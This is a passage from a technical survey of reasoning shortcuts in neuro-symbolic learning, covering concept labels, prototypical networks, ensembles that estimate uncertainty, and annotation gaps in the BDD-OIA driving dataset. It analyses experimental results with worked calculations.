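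A learned rule is in effect a table with 4 × 4 = 16 entries, each either "odd" or "even". Suppose the extractor maps both even digits to one value and both odd digits to another. The model then uses only four entries, and the other 12 can take either value, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 tables. There are 12 ways to choose the two values, so this kind of collapse alone produces 49,152 combinations. Adding the remaining cases and doubling for the order gives 110,640.

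Most of these combinations differ only in table entries that the model never uses, so the model has fewer distinct behaviors than there are combinations. But the unused entries matter if a person corrects a concept by hand, because the correction can make the model use an entry that was never trained.

Without concept labels, trained models showed the same collapse. On the ten-digit version of MNIST-SumParity, a standard concept bottleneck model, which derives its answer only from its predicted concepts, had a task F1 of 90% and a concept F1 of 9%. Two neuro-symbolic models that learn their rules had task scores of 94% and 99%, with a concept F1 of 7% each. Their collapse score of 0.80 suggests that they used only two of the ten digit values. But on ordinary MNIST-Addition, where the data excludes joint shortcuts, the bottleneck model reached 99% on the concepts without concept labels.

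Bortolotti and colleagues then gave the bottleneck model concept labels, rule supervision or both. Rule supervision trains the rule directly on true concepts and their correct answers. They trained on the version without even-odd pairs and tested on those pairs. All scores are F1 in per cent.

| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Familiar pairs | New pairs | Learned rule on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
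| None | None | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| None | Full | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| Full | None | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| Full | Full | 97 | 97 | 69 |

The model trained without labels scored 1% on a yes-or-no question, far below chance, so it was systematically wrong, like the model that subtracts. Full concept labels raised the score only to 40%. They teach the extractor to read every digit, but no training example teaches the rule for an even digit followed by an odd one. If the rule had been fixed, reading the digits correctly would have been enough. Both kinds of supervision together raised the score to 97%, though the learned rule still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

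In a further experiment on MNIST-SumParity, the researchers increased concept supervision from 0% to 100%. Concept quality and rule quality improved, and collapse decreased. Adding entropy, reconstruction or contrastive learning did not further improve concepts or rules. Contrastive learning, which trains the model to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, did reduce collapse.

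This seems to conflict with the results on MNIST-EvenOdd, where entropy made the labels effective, but the tasks differ in how much a label on one digit reveals about the others. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the sums connect all the even digits, so a correct 4 determines the rest. Parity doesn't connect the digits this way. Even with the rule fixed and every digit given its own value, there are 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 valid mappings of the ten digits, compared with two in MNIST-EvenOdd. The network can also read some images of a 4 as 4 and others as 2 without changing any answer. Making it use all ten values therefore does little to determine which digit each value stands for. If the parity rule is fixed but different digits may share a value, fixing the value of the 4 ensures only that every other digit keeps its parity, so all ten digits' values must be fixed.

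## Training experiments with one or a few labelled examples per concept

The 2023 experiment on MNIST-EvenOdd used concept labels only for the digits 4 and 9. The other eight digits needed no labels, but the training data contains about 3,360 images of a 4 or a 9. One could instead label a single image of each digit, ten in total. Training is needed to test whether the network would generalise from one labelled image to every image of that digit.

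### Comparing images with labelled examples

*Right for the Right Reasons*, by Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia, replaces the usual concept extractor with a prototypical network, which classifies an image by its distance from labelled examples. For digits it works in four steps:

1. An embedding network turns each image into 64 numbers, which we can treat as a point in space.
2. For each digit, the method averages the points of its labelled images. This average is the digit's prototype. With a single labelled image, the prototype is simply that image's point.
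3. The method measures the distance from a new image to every prototype and turns the distances into probabilities.
4. The rules use these probabilities as before.

If $z$ is the point for the new image and $m_c$ the prototype for the value $c$, the probability in the third step is

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

An image at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9 is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to be a 4 as a 9.

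Training changes the embedding network and therefore the prototypes, so the method recomputes them during training. If a value has several labelled images, the method uses some of them to form the prototype, and the loss is lower when the network places the others close to it. Images without concept labels contribute through their task labels and the rules.

### Why one label affects other images

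An ordinary classifier can minimise a cross-entropy term on ten labelled images by fitting only those ten, and still use a shortcut on thousands of unlabelled images, because nothing in the loss connects an unlabelled 4 to the labelled one. A prototypical network uses the labelled 4 to define what counts as a 4, so it can read an unlabelled 4 as a 6 only if it places that image closer to the labelled 6 than to the labelled 4. This is hard to do for all the 4s that resemble the labelled one, because images that look alike usually get similar embeddings.

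A theorem in the paper describes how the task loss moves the point of an unlabelled image:

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = 2 \sum_c \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_c}\, p_c\, (m_c - \bar{m}), \qquad \bar{m} = \sum_{c'} p_{c'} m_{c'}$$

The point $\bar{m}$ is the average of all prototypes, weighted by the current probabilities of their values. Each prototype attracts or repels the image. The effect is stronger when the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the prototype's value, and when that value is already probable because the image lies near the prototype.

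Suppose an image of a 4 and an image of a 6 are labelled with their sum, 10. The network gives the first image a 60% probability of being a 4 and 40% of being a 9, and the second 70% of being a 6 and 30% of being a 1. Of the four combinations, only 4 and 6, with a probability of 0.42, and 9 and 1, with 0.12, add up to 10. Given the sum, the first image is a 4 with a probability of 78%, so DeepProbLog's loss moves it towards the prototype for 4 and away from the one for 9. If the distances to the prototypes had favoured 9 and 1, the same update would have reinforced the wrong pair. One label per digit therefore helps only if these distances are mostly right early in training.

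Andolfi and Giunchiglia contrast this update with that of standard networks, but an ordinary softmax layer has a gradient of the same form, with a learned weight vector in place of each prototype. The formula alone therefore does not explain the advantage. The difference is that the prototype for "4" always comes from an image of a 4, while the weight vector for "4" can come to represent any digit that fits the sums.

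### The clustering assumption

The paper also counts the shortcuts that remain. Like the earlier proofs, it assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the task label. It adds a clustering assumption, under which all images with the same true value are nearest to the same prototype, and images with different values are nearest to different prototypes. The prototype may still be the wrong one. For example, all 4s could be nearest to the prototype for 9.

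Let $\mathcal{H}_i$ be the set of values of concept $i$ that have at least one labelled example. The remaining maps are those that satisfy

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha_i(g) = g_i \text{ whenever } g_i \in \mathcal{H}_i$$

for every configuration $g$ in the training data. (The formula printed in the paper has "and" in place of "whenever", which no map could satisfy once two values of a concept have labels.) The count is the same as if annotators had labelled every image with one of those values. The clustering assumption thus turns one labelled image into a pin.

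The proof assumes such clusters but does not show that training produces them. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the assumption would make most of the ten labels unnecessary, because if each digit has its own prototype, the only remaining shortcut exchanges even and odd digits, and one labelled digit rules it out. In the experiments, however, results got worse when fewer digits had a label.

### Ten labelled digits

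Andolfi and Giunchiglia chose one image of each digit at random and trained each model ten times. They gave the same ten images to ordinary networks, together with more than 150 rotated, shifted or distorted copies. Some of these networks trained on the labelled images first (pretraining), some used them alongside the sums, and some did both. Others did a round of pretraining before each round of training on the sums.

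The table gives the concept F1 in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Use of the ten labelled images | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 4 ± 5 | 4 ± 4 | 5 ± 4 |
| Alongside the sums | 15 ± 7 | 45 ± 27 | 37 ± 35 |
| Pretraining | 55 ± 28 | 42 ± 28 | 39 ± 25 |
| Pretraining, then alongside the sums | 81 ± 26 | 71 ± 29 | 64 ± 34 |
| Alternating with the sums | 81 ± 33 | 94 ± 12 | 19 ± 26 |
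| Prototypes, without altered copies | 96 ± 4 | 98 ± 1 | 95 ± 3 |

The prototypes did well with all three model families, and their results varied much less between runs than those of ordinary networks, which succeeded in some runs and failed in others with the same labels. Alternating training did almost as well as the prototypes with Semantic Loss but helped little with Logic Tensor Networks.

The prototypical models had four convolutional blocks with batch normalisation, while the baselines kept the standard network from rsbench. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the network rather than the prototypes.

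The paper also repeated the 2023 approach, with a label on every image of a 4 or a 9. Together with the entropy term, these labels gave a concept F1 of 96% for DeepProbLog and 98% for Logic Tensor Networks, but only 31% for Semantic Loss. For DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, prototypes gave about the same F1 with ten labelled images instead of thousands.

For Semantic Loss, concepts improved but task F1 fell from 99% to 74%, although accuracy on the sums fell only from 99% to 97%. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the drop in F1 to occasional wrong sums, which this model family permits. The average F1 across sums would fall this far if the model sometimes predicted one sum that never occurs in the test data. That sum would score zero, and averaging it with three sums at about 98% gives 74%.

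A further experiment varied the amount of unlabelled data from 10% to 100% of the training set. The ordinary models were unstable despite pretraining and continued concept labels. The prototypical models stayed stable and improved as the data grew. This fits the explanation above, since the sums can outweigh a few isolated labels in an ordinary network.

### Shapes, colours and a harder test on driving scenes

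Kand-Logic is a version of the Kandinsky task. Each example has three pictures with three objects each, and each object is a red, yellow or blue square, circle or triangle. The answer is yes if the three pictures have the same kind of repetition in shape or in colour, for instance if each contains exactly two objects of the same colour.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled nine objects, one for each combination of shape and colour, so each shape and each colour had three labelled examples. A separate detector first located the objects in the pictures. With prototypes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 25% to 94%.

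The low starting score is not clear evidence of a shortcut, because a model with a shortcut fits the task labels, and DeepProbLog had failed to learn the task. Without concept labels, it answered only 50% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, with a task F1 of 33%. A model that always gives the same answer gets these scores on balanced data.

Most of the improvement also came from the labels rather than the prototypes. An ordinary DeepProbLog model pretrained on the same nine objects and their altered copies reached a concept F1 of 91%. The prototypes made a larger difference to the answers, raising task F1 from 80% to 99%.

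Even so, about 6% of the concepts were wrong. Each example has 18 concepts, so if the errors were scattered randomly, only about a third of the examples would have none. The task F1 of 99% suggests that most of these errors did not change the answer.

On the real dashcam images of BDD-OIA, the prototypes did much worse. The researchers used full annotations of 126 images, or 2,646 concept labels, and tested only DeepProbLog. Concept F1 rose from 8% to 16%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The predictions collapsed onto a few values less often, but F1 on the driving actions fell from about 60% to 41%. This test also used more supervision than the other two, since many concepts had far more than one labelled example.

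### Values without a labelled example

The prototype results so far all used labelled examples of every value. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tested the method with no labelled examples for some values. In that case, the method creates each missing prototype by averaging the known prototypes and adding random noise. This requires at least two labelled values for each concept, so a yes-or-no concept always needs an example of both "yes" and "no".

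On Kand-Logic, missing values were costly. The table shows the concept F1 in per cent.

| Values without an example | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| 1 | 65 | 73 | 64 |
| 2 | 42 | 55 | 41 |
| No concept labels | 25 | 22 | 22 |

Since every concept needs two labelled values, the row with two missing values must refer to one missing shape and one missing colour. Under the clustering assumption, this should do no harm, because if squares and circles have the right prototypes and triangles form their own cluster, only one prototype is left for the triangles. In the experiment, however, DeepProbLog lost more than half of its concept F1. The assumption evidently fails when a value's prototype starts at a random point instead of a real example.

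On MNIST-EvenOdd, models given only two labelled images did better than the models without concept labels, and each additional labelled digit helped. Results were best when the noise was set so that an invented prototype had a 99% chance of lying no farther from the average than the farthest known prototype. With more noise, performance dropped, most of all when four digits had no example.

The architecture thus allows training with very few examples per value, but leaving values out is risky because training did not reliably recover them, although the rules could in theory supply them.

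### Soft symbol grounding with prototypes

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, keep the prototypes but change how the rules enter training. Their method, Soft-PNet, has no loss function that encodes the rules of a particular task. It works with a stored list of concept combinations that satisfy them:

1. Before training, a solver or generator produces the list. For sums it contains all 100 digit pairs.
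2. For each training example, the method selects combinations that fit the task label and keeps those that the prototypes make most probable, up to 20 for the digit sums.
3. In later rounds, it proposes a valid alternative to each stored combination. It always accepts a more probable alternative and occasionally accepts a less probable one, so that the search can leave a poor starting point.
4. It weights the stored combinations by their probability, adds up the weights for each concept value, and trains the network towards the resulting probabilities.

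A temperature $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best combination:

$$w_j = \frac{p(c^{(j)} \mid x)^{1/\gamma}}{\sum_l p(c^{(l)} \mid x)^{1/\gamma}}$$

In the earlier example with the sum 10, a temperature of 1 gives the pair 4 and 6 a weight of 78% and the pair 9 and 1 a weight of 22%. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights become 92% and 8%.

If the list is complete and the temperature is 1, the fourth step has the same gradient as DeepProbLog's loss. This result is not in the paper, but it follows from differentiating both losses. Soft-PNet therefore differs from DeepProbLog in that it can use sharper targets and can work with a partial list when there are too many combinations to enumerate. On MNIST-EvenOdd, only the sharper targets can matter, because no sum has more than nine digit pairs. The method trains on the most probable pair it has found.

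Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with prototypes trained by Semantic Loss, using one labelled example per digit or per combination of shape and colour. They ran each model ten times, with these concept F1 scores in per cent:

| Task | Labelled examples | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 83.3 ± 19.7 | 95.9 ± 8.0 |
| Visual Sudoku | 4 | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 98.6 ± 0.6 |
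| Kand-Logic | 9 | 81.8 ± 5.4 | 79.2 ± 3.5 |

Soft-PNet was better only on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the older method scored far below the 98 ± 1 reported in the original paper. Galván-López and colleagues say that some of the older method's runs collapsed into shortcuts. The two studies chose the labelled images differently and used different numbers of altered copies, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, the low score shows that one labelled image per digit does not guarantee success, even with prototypes. Soft-PNet's spread of eight points suggests that it also had some bad runs.

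Its more consistent benefit is speed. Training took 14% less time per round on MNIST-EvenOdd and about half the time on Visual Sudoku.

Visual Sudoku is a good test of concept labels because its rules are the same for every digit. The model trains on 4 × 4 boards of handwritten digits from 1 to 4, labelled only as valid or invalid. Any permutation of the digits keeps valid boards valid, so a shared network has 4! = 24 valid mappings, and three digits must be pinned to their correct values to leave only the right one. An earlier form of soft grounding that used no concept labels judged about 75% of the boards correctly but read only 32% of the digits correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With four labelled images, the new method and a different network, digit accuracy rose to 99%.

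The researchers tested Soft-PNet on this task with parts removed. When the prototypes were no longer used to score the stored boards, digit accuracy fell from 99% to 90% and the F1 on board validity fell from 88% to 32%. They call this the most damaging change, but in their results, keeping only one stored board per example did more damage, lowering digit accuracy to 73% and board F1 to 3%. One labelled image per digit is therefore not enough if training is restricted to a single interpretation of each board too early.

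### Letting a trained model choose the labels

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which values to label. An alternative is to label the concepts that a trained model predicts with the least confidence. Takemura and colleagues measure uncertainty by listing the valid mappings with a solver. A trained network, however, provides only its own probabilities, and a network that has learned a shortcut can assign high probability to the wrong concepts.

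In the driving example, a car must stop, but the network cannot determine whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian. If it treats the two concepts as independent and gives each a probability of 50%, it gives a probability of 25% to neither being present. It then predicts "stop" with only 75% probability, and training penalises it. The penalty disappears only when the network gives at least one of the two concepts a probability of 100%. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* proves that models that assume independence can never represent uncertainty over some combinations of concepts.

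An ensemble gets around this limitation by combining several networks. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train the members one after another. Member $t$ maximises

$$\log p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x; K) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{\theta_t}(C \mid x) \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_{\theta_j}(C \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_{\theta_t}(C \mid x)\big)$$

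The first term rewards correct answers. The KL divergence gives a new member a higher score the further its concepts are from the average of the ensemble so far. The entropy $H$ rewards uncertainty within the member. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ balance the three terms.

In the driving task, one member might classify both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another might classify both as pedestrians. Each gives the right action with full confidence. Their averaged prediction is split between the two concepts but remains certain about green lights, which both members classify the same way. The model can then request a label for the concept or the image with the highest entropy.

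Marconato and colleagues found that five to ten ensemble members were enough for a large improvement, although capturing every shortcut could require as many members as there are valid mappings. On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of DeepProbLog's concepts from 69% to 37%. Training time grows in proportion to the number of members.

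Uncertainty in the ensemble does not always indicate a shortcut. On MNIST-Half, BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0. However, the training sums also determine the digit 1, so labelling it would not rule out any shortcut. The KL term rewards disagreement about any concept, and only the task loss limits this disagreement.

Marconato and colleagues started by giving DeepProbLog labels for ten red squares in a Kandinsky task. They then requested labels for further objects, chosen according to the model's uncertainty. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests, while random choice levelled off at about 75%. DeepProbLog without BEARS did no better than random choice, as we would expect if its confidence is only weakly related to its errors.

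This experiment tested how well a model can choose which examples to label when the number of labels is fixed, not whether some values can go without labels. If all nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common, 50 random objects almost certainly include every one. Random choice therefore probably covered all the values too, but it still did worse than the model's choice.

The number of labels was also not especially small. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, an ordinary DeepProbLog model reached 92% concept accuracy with nine labelled objects and their altered copies. The two results are not directly comparable, because that model received each object separately from a detector, but they suggest that the way a network processes objects can reduce the number of labels needed as much as choosing good examples can.

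### Measuring uncertainty with a single model

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) aims for the same kind of uncertainty without an ensemble. It drops the assumption that concepts are independent, so a single model can spread its probability over combinations such as "red light, no pedestrian" and "pedestrian, no red light".

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, use the symmetries of the rules instead. They take an already trained model and average its concept probabilities over a group $G$ of relabellings that leave every answer unchanged:

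$$p_{\text{avg}}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{r \in G} p(r(c) \mid x)$$

Here $r(c)$ is the combination that the relabelling $r$ turns $c$ into.

For the XOR of two bits, a shared network could read both bits correctly or flip both. If a model is certain of (0, 1), averaging over the two readings gives 50% each to (0, 1) and (1, 0) without changing its answer. A prediction is more ambiguous when the relabellings can turn it into more combinations, so counting these combinations could help to choose what to label. On MNIST tasks with shortcuts, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf report better calibration than with an ensemble trained for diversity.

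The averaging can detect only shortcuts that come from a symmetry. In both shortcuts on MNIST-Half, the model reads different digits as the same one. No one-to-one relabelling of the digits produces this error, so averaging over such relabellings would leave the model as confident as before. In addition, the reported gain is in calibration, which does not by itself show how many fewer labels a model would need if it chose its own examples.

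## Driving scenes with incomplete human labels

MNIST includes the correct digit for every image, so researchers can hide as many concept labels as they like and still know what they are. For road scenes, someone has to look at each frame and decide whether a lane is free or a light applies to the car, and these judgements can be missing or wrong.

BDD-OIA, the real driving dataset in rsbench, depends on such judgements. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as 22,924 five-second clips from BDD100K, a larger collection of driving videos. The original protocol uses only the last frame of each clip. Annotators marked which of four actions the car could take (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and which of 21 yes-or-no concepts were reasons for those actions.

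Marconato and colleagues trained models on about 16,000 of these frames in 2023 and tested them on 4,500. They used DeepProbLog because it was the only one of their three model families that guarantees that actions obey the rules, for example that the car cannot stop and move forward at once. A left turn needs at least one of three permitting concepts (a left lane, a green light for the left turn, or traffic to follow on the left) and none of three forbidding concepts (no left lane, an obstacle on the left, or a solid line on the left).

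A single network predicted all 21 concepts from 2,048 numbers that summarise the whole frame. DeepProbLog treats these predictions as independent given the frame. But each prediction could depend on anything in the frame, not only on the true value of its own concept, so the network could use a red light as evidence for a pedestrian.

### Better concepts, lower action scores

The table gives the average F1 scores in per cent over ten runs.

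| Model | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised concept F1 by 21 points and lowered action F1 by about three. The entropy term, which needs no annotation, raised concept F1 by 9 points by itself and gave the best action score. It also made the concepts more stable, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 6.2 points to 0.3. This is a little surprising, because the term rewards predicting each concept in half of all frames, and many of these concepts are much rarer.

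For the "concept labels only" row, Marconato and colleagues trained the extractor on the concept labels, froze it, and used DeepProbLog only to derive the actions, so the action labels could not influence the concepts. Concept F1 was 60.3%, compared with 60.5% under joint training. The action labels therefore had almost no effect on the concepts on average, and interference between the two objectives does not explain why concept F1 stopped near 60%. Joint training did improve action prediction by 3.4 points.

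CBM-AUC, an earlier model by Sawada and Nakamura, scored higher than jointly trained DeepProbLog on both measures. It learns additional concepts without labels and passes all its concepts through a linear layer, so information that the 21 named concepts miss can still affect the predicted actions. However, it does not guarantee that the actions obey the rules. The trade-off between concepts and actions appears here in a model that must derive every action from the named concepts by fixed rules, and CBM-AUC's higher scores show that it is not a general law.

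Model selection may also have influenced the trade-off, because the researchers again put task F1 first when they chose the learning rate.

### Newer results on BDD-OIA

The scores above are from 2023, and newer papers report results in ways that are hard to compare with them. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the best scores for predicting reasons among the models it compares, with an overall F1 of 55.1% and a mean F1 of 38.4%. Both are lower than the 60.5% from 2023, but the averaging may differ. For a concept found in 5% of frames, a model that never predicts it still gets an F1 of about 49% if the score averages the F1s for "present" and "absent", but gets zero if the score counts only "present".

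*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses a reduced version of the dataset with six concepts and one decision, stop or forward. The method adds traffic rules as soft penalties. A hard rule that red and green lights exclude each other assigns zero probability to any scene that contains both. The soft version multiplies the scene's probability by a factor below one, so a mistaken rule does less damage.

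Without concept labels, DeepProbLog had a concept F1 of 30.9% and the soft rules reached 36.2%. Full concept supervision reached only 45.6%, so the soft rules gained about a third as much as full supervision did. The low score with full supervision suggests a limit in the features, since this experiment also used frozen summaries of each frame, and labels can't restore details missing from those summaries.

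Decision accuracy hardly changed, at 76.6%, 76.8% and 77.0%. Full concept supervision did not lower it here, possibly because of a difference in the labels. A fixed rule connects the concepts to the decision in Song and Hoehndorf's audited six-concept version, whereas some concept labels in the full dataset contradict the action labels.

### Why labels failed for left turns

The contradictions are clearest for left turns. In many frames where the car could turn left, the annotations mark the concepts that would permit the turn as absent. Marconato and colleagues found that every version of DeepProbLog also predicted these concepts as absent. Concept labels improved predictions of the concepts behind the other three actions, but not of those behind left turns.

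One possible cause is that the 21 concepts are reasons for actions, and an annotator who has given one reason may not tick another that also applies. The training data then records the unticked concept as absent, even though the annotator only left it unmentioned.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what such a label does. Let $p_1, p_2, p_3$ be the probabilities of the three permitting concepts, and suppose the network correctly rules out all three forbidding concepts. DeepProbLog then allows the left turn with probability $1 - P$, where

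$$P = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$$

If the annotation wrongly marks all three permitting concepts as absent and $\lambda$ is the weight of the concept labels, the loss for this frame is

$$-\log(1-P) - \lambda \log P$$

The action label pushes $P$ towards 0, and the concept labels push it towards 1. The loss is lowest at $P = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the left turn, which is the correct action, has probability $1/(1+\lambda)$. Marconato and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 5, which give it a probability of 91%, 50% and 17%. At a weight of 1, if the three concepts are equally likely, each has a probability of about 21%, so the model predicts that all three are absent.

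More training cannot resolve this conflict, because under the rules no combination of concepts matches both the action label and the concept labels. Part of the drop in action F1 may therefore come from the annotation. One could check this by applying the rules directly to the human concept labels and counting how often they produce the human action labels.

Some rows in the paper's table of concept counts are probably in the wrong place, so the table cannot be used to determine how rare the permitting concepts are. It lists riders as obstacles 5,255 times and cars only 233 times, which is implausible for dashcam images. It also lists 154, 885 and 365 annotations for the three left-turn concepts, compared with 6,081, 4,022 and 2,161 for their counterparts on the right, but these counts may be misplaced too.

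### A missing label and a false "absent"

If the same three labels were missing, the term with $\lambda$ would disappear from the loss. The action label would then require at least one permitting concept, which leaves seven of the eight combinations. The network might still choose the wrong one, but nothing would push it to reject all seven. Unlike a missing label, a false negative (a present concept marked as absent) trains the network to predict that the concept is absent.

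Missing labels and negative labels are easy to confuse in a data file that stores only ones and zeros. Suppose 100 frames look alike to the network and all show a pedestrian, but annotators marked the pedestrian in 40 and left 60 blank. If the file stores blanks as zeros, the concept loss is lowest when the network assigns a 40% probability to a pedestrian being present. The network then predicts "no pedestrian" for all 100 frames, including the 40 with a correct label. If training ignores the blanks, the loss is lowest when that probability is 100%.

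*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) avoids the confusion by coding each concept as 1 if present, 0 if absent and −1 if not annotated. Each concept has about 1,000 annotated samples, spread over training and test data, and many images have no annotation for most concepts. A frozen image network supplies the features, a concept layer learns from the partial annotations, and a sparse linear classifier derives the answer.

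The samples for each concept include both presences and absences. Both are necessary because, if annotators recorded only presences and training ignored every blank, a network could minimize the concept loss by predicting every concept in every image.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the two ways of handling missing labels on ImageNet, using 4,751 concepts. An object detector checks each training image only for concepts associated with the image's class. The original training procedure treated all other concepts as absent. When training ignored them instead, an average of 106 more unchecked concepts per image had activations above 0.5.

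People inspected 453 image-concept pairs to check whether these extra activations were errors. Among sampled unchecked concepts with high activation, 72.9% were visible in the image, so storing them as zeros would have created many false negatives. The rest were not visible, so ignoring blanks also allows some false positives. The 72.9% figure applies only to unchecked concepts with high activation, not to all unchecked concepts.

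### Three kinds of gaps

Even when a data file marks missing labels correctly, their effect depends on where they occur. The following constructed cases use the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" and an extractor that takes the whole frame as input. The pair (1, 0) means there is a red light and no pedestrian.

Annotators may leave out a whole concept, for example by labeling the red light in every frame but never the pedestrian. In frames without a red light, the action shows whether there is a pedestrian, because the car stops if there is one and goes if there isn't. At a red light the car stops either way, so the extractor can report "no pedestrian" at every red light and still match all the labels. In the ambulance described earlier, this shortcut would endanger pedestrians.

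In MNIST-Addition, the rules can also supply missing concept labels. If annotators label only the left digit in every pair, subtracting it from the sum gives the right digit. In general, this works only when, given the labelled concepts, different values of the missing concept lead to different task labels. Addition meets this condition for every pair of digits, but the stopping rule meets it only when the light is not red.

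Annotators may also label some configurations completely and others not at all. If only (1, 1) has no labels, the extractor can map it to any of the three configurations that make the car stop, two of which are wrong. If only (0, 0) has no labels, no shortcut is possible, because it is the only configuration in which the car goes. An annotator with limited time could skip all "go" frames in this task and focus on frames where several reasons to stop occur together.

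Twenty-one concepts can combine in more than two million ways, although the rules exclude many of them. Most of the remaining combinations never appear in a training set of 16,000 frames, let alone with a label. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports that pretraining an ordinary DeepProbLog model on 126 annotated driving frames gave a concept F1 of 5%, no better than the 8% without concept labels. Another ordinary model, with a separate extractor for each concept, also trained on the annotated frames, but its concept F1 fell sharply as the researchers added unlabelled frames. The prototype-based model's score was low but did not fall.

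Finally, labels may be missing more often for some values of a concept. Suppose annotators label every red light correctly, but label the pedestrian only when there is one. Some of the missing "absent" labels can be inferred from the "go" frames, since a car can go only if there is no pedestrian. But no "go" frame is a (1, 0) frame, because the light is red in (1, 0), so the extractor can still report a pedestrian at every red light. This mistake is less dangerous than overlooking a pedestrian, but it is still a shortcut.

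On MNIST-EvenOdd, the rules can determine a digit that has no labels. If every digit except 7 has labels, the training sum 3 + 7 = 10 determines the 7. But if only the even digits have labels, the five shortcuts among the odd digits remain.

Missing labels can also distort a network's probabilities if some values are left out more often than others, even if training ignores the blanks. For example, half the frames in a group of dark frames might contain a pedestrian, but all of them look alike to the network. If annotators label 80% of the empty frames and only 20% of those with a pedestrian, the network learns a pedestrian probability of 20% instead of 50%. This distortion disappears in clear frames, where the image shows whether a pedestrian is present.

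### Labels for properties instead of concepts

Annotators sometimes know a general property of an object without knowing exactly what it is. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of partial supervision using ontologies. An ontology, such as the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, formally defines classes and the relations between them. Moose translates an ontology into a circuit for training a network, much as DeepProbLog does with its rules.

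In the digit experiments, the model learns without digit labels, using statements about an image such as "the digit is even" or "the digit is prime". The first statement leaves five possible digits, and the two together leave only the digit 2.

Such statements are useful only if the rules also require every image to show one of the ten digits. Otherwise, an image could be even without being any of the digits, and the statement "even" would not train the digit predictions at all. The type of ontology that Moose uses cannot express this requirement, so Mashkova and colleagues add closure rules under which exactly one of the ten digits applies.

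The table shows the share of digits that each model identified correctly, in per cent over five runs.

| What the model observes | DeepProbLog | Moose with closure rules |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of a single image | 42.1 ± 1.3 | 48.1 ± 10.1 |
| Two consecutive digits and whether they are prime or composite | 38.9 ± 3.2 | 74.6 ± 0.3 |
| Two digits that differ by two, with the same properties and parity | 59.6 ± 13.6 | 96.1 ± 7.2 |

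The paper does not count shortcuts for these tasks, but we can count them by hand if we assume that 0 and 1 are neither prime nor composite and that the training data covers every digit and property. With single images, the properties identify 0, 1, 2 and 9, but cannot distinguish among 3, 5 and 7 or among 4, 6 and 8. A model that reads each image separately therefore has 27 × 27 = 729 valid mappings. A model that guesses within the two groups would get 60% of the digits right on average, and Moose came within 12 points of this.

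Relations between images remove the ambiguity. If consecutive digits must map to consecutive digits, with 0 following 9, only ten rotations are possible. Every rotation except the intended one changes which digits are prime or composite, so the second task has no shortcut for this extractor. Moose still misclassified a quarter of the digits. As on MNIST-EvenOdd, training did not find the solution that the rules determined.

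In the paper's pizza experiment, by contrast, the topping labels are in effect complete. The model learns the toppings of a pizza from its type, and the rules determine every topping of every training pizza. But anchovies and olives always occur together in the four training types, and Moose identified only 68.1% of the toppings correctly on five new types that separate the two. More topping labels on the training images would repeat what the rules already provide. To learn the difference, the model needs a pizza with one of these toppings but not the other.

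## What wrong concept labels do

In BDD-OIA, some concept labels contradict the action labels, and checking the annotations against the driving rules reveals those errors. Other wrong labels fit the rules and are much harder to notice. A pin with a wrong value always excludes the intended mapping. If no other valid mapping has that value, the solver finds no solution, which reveals the error. Otherwise at least one shortcut remains, and if the labels exclude every other mapping, the solver reports that shortcut as the only solution.

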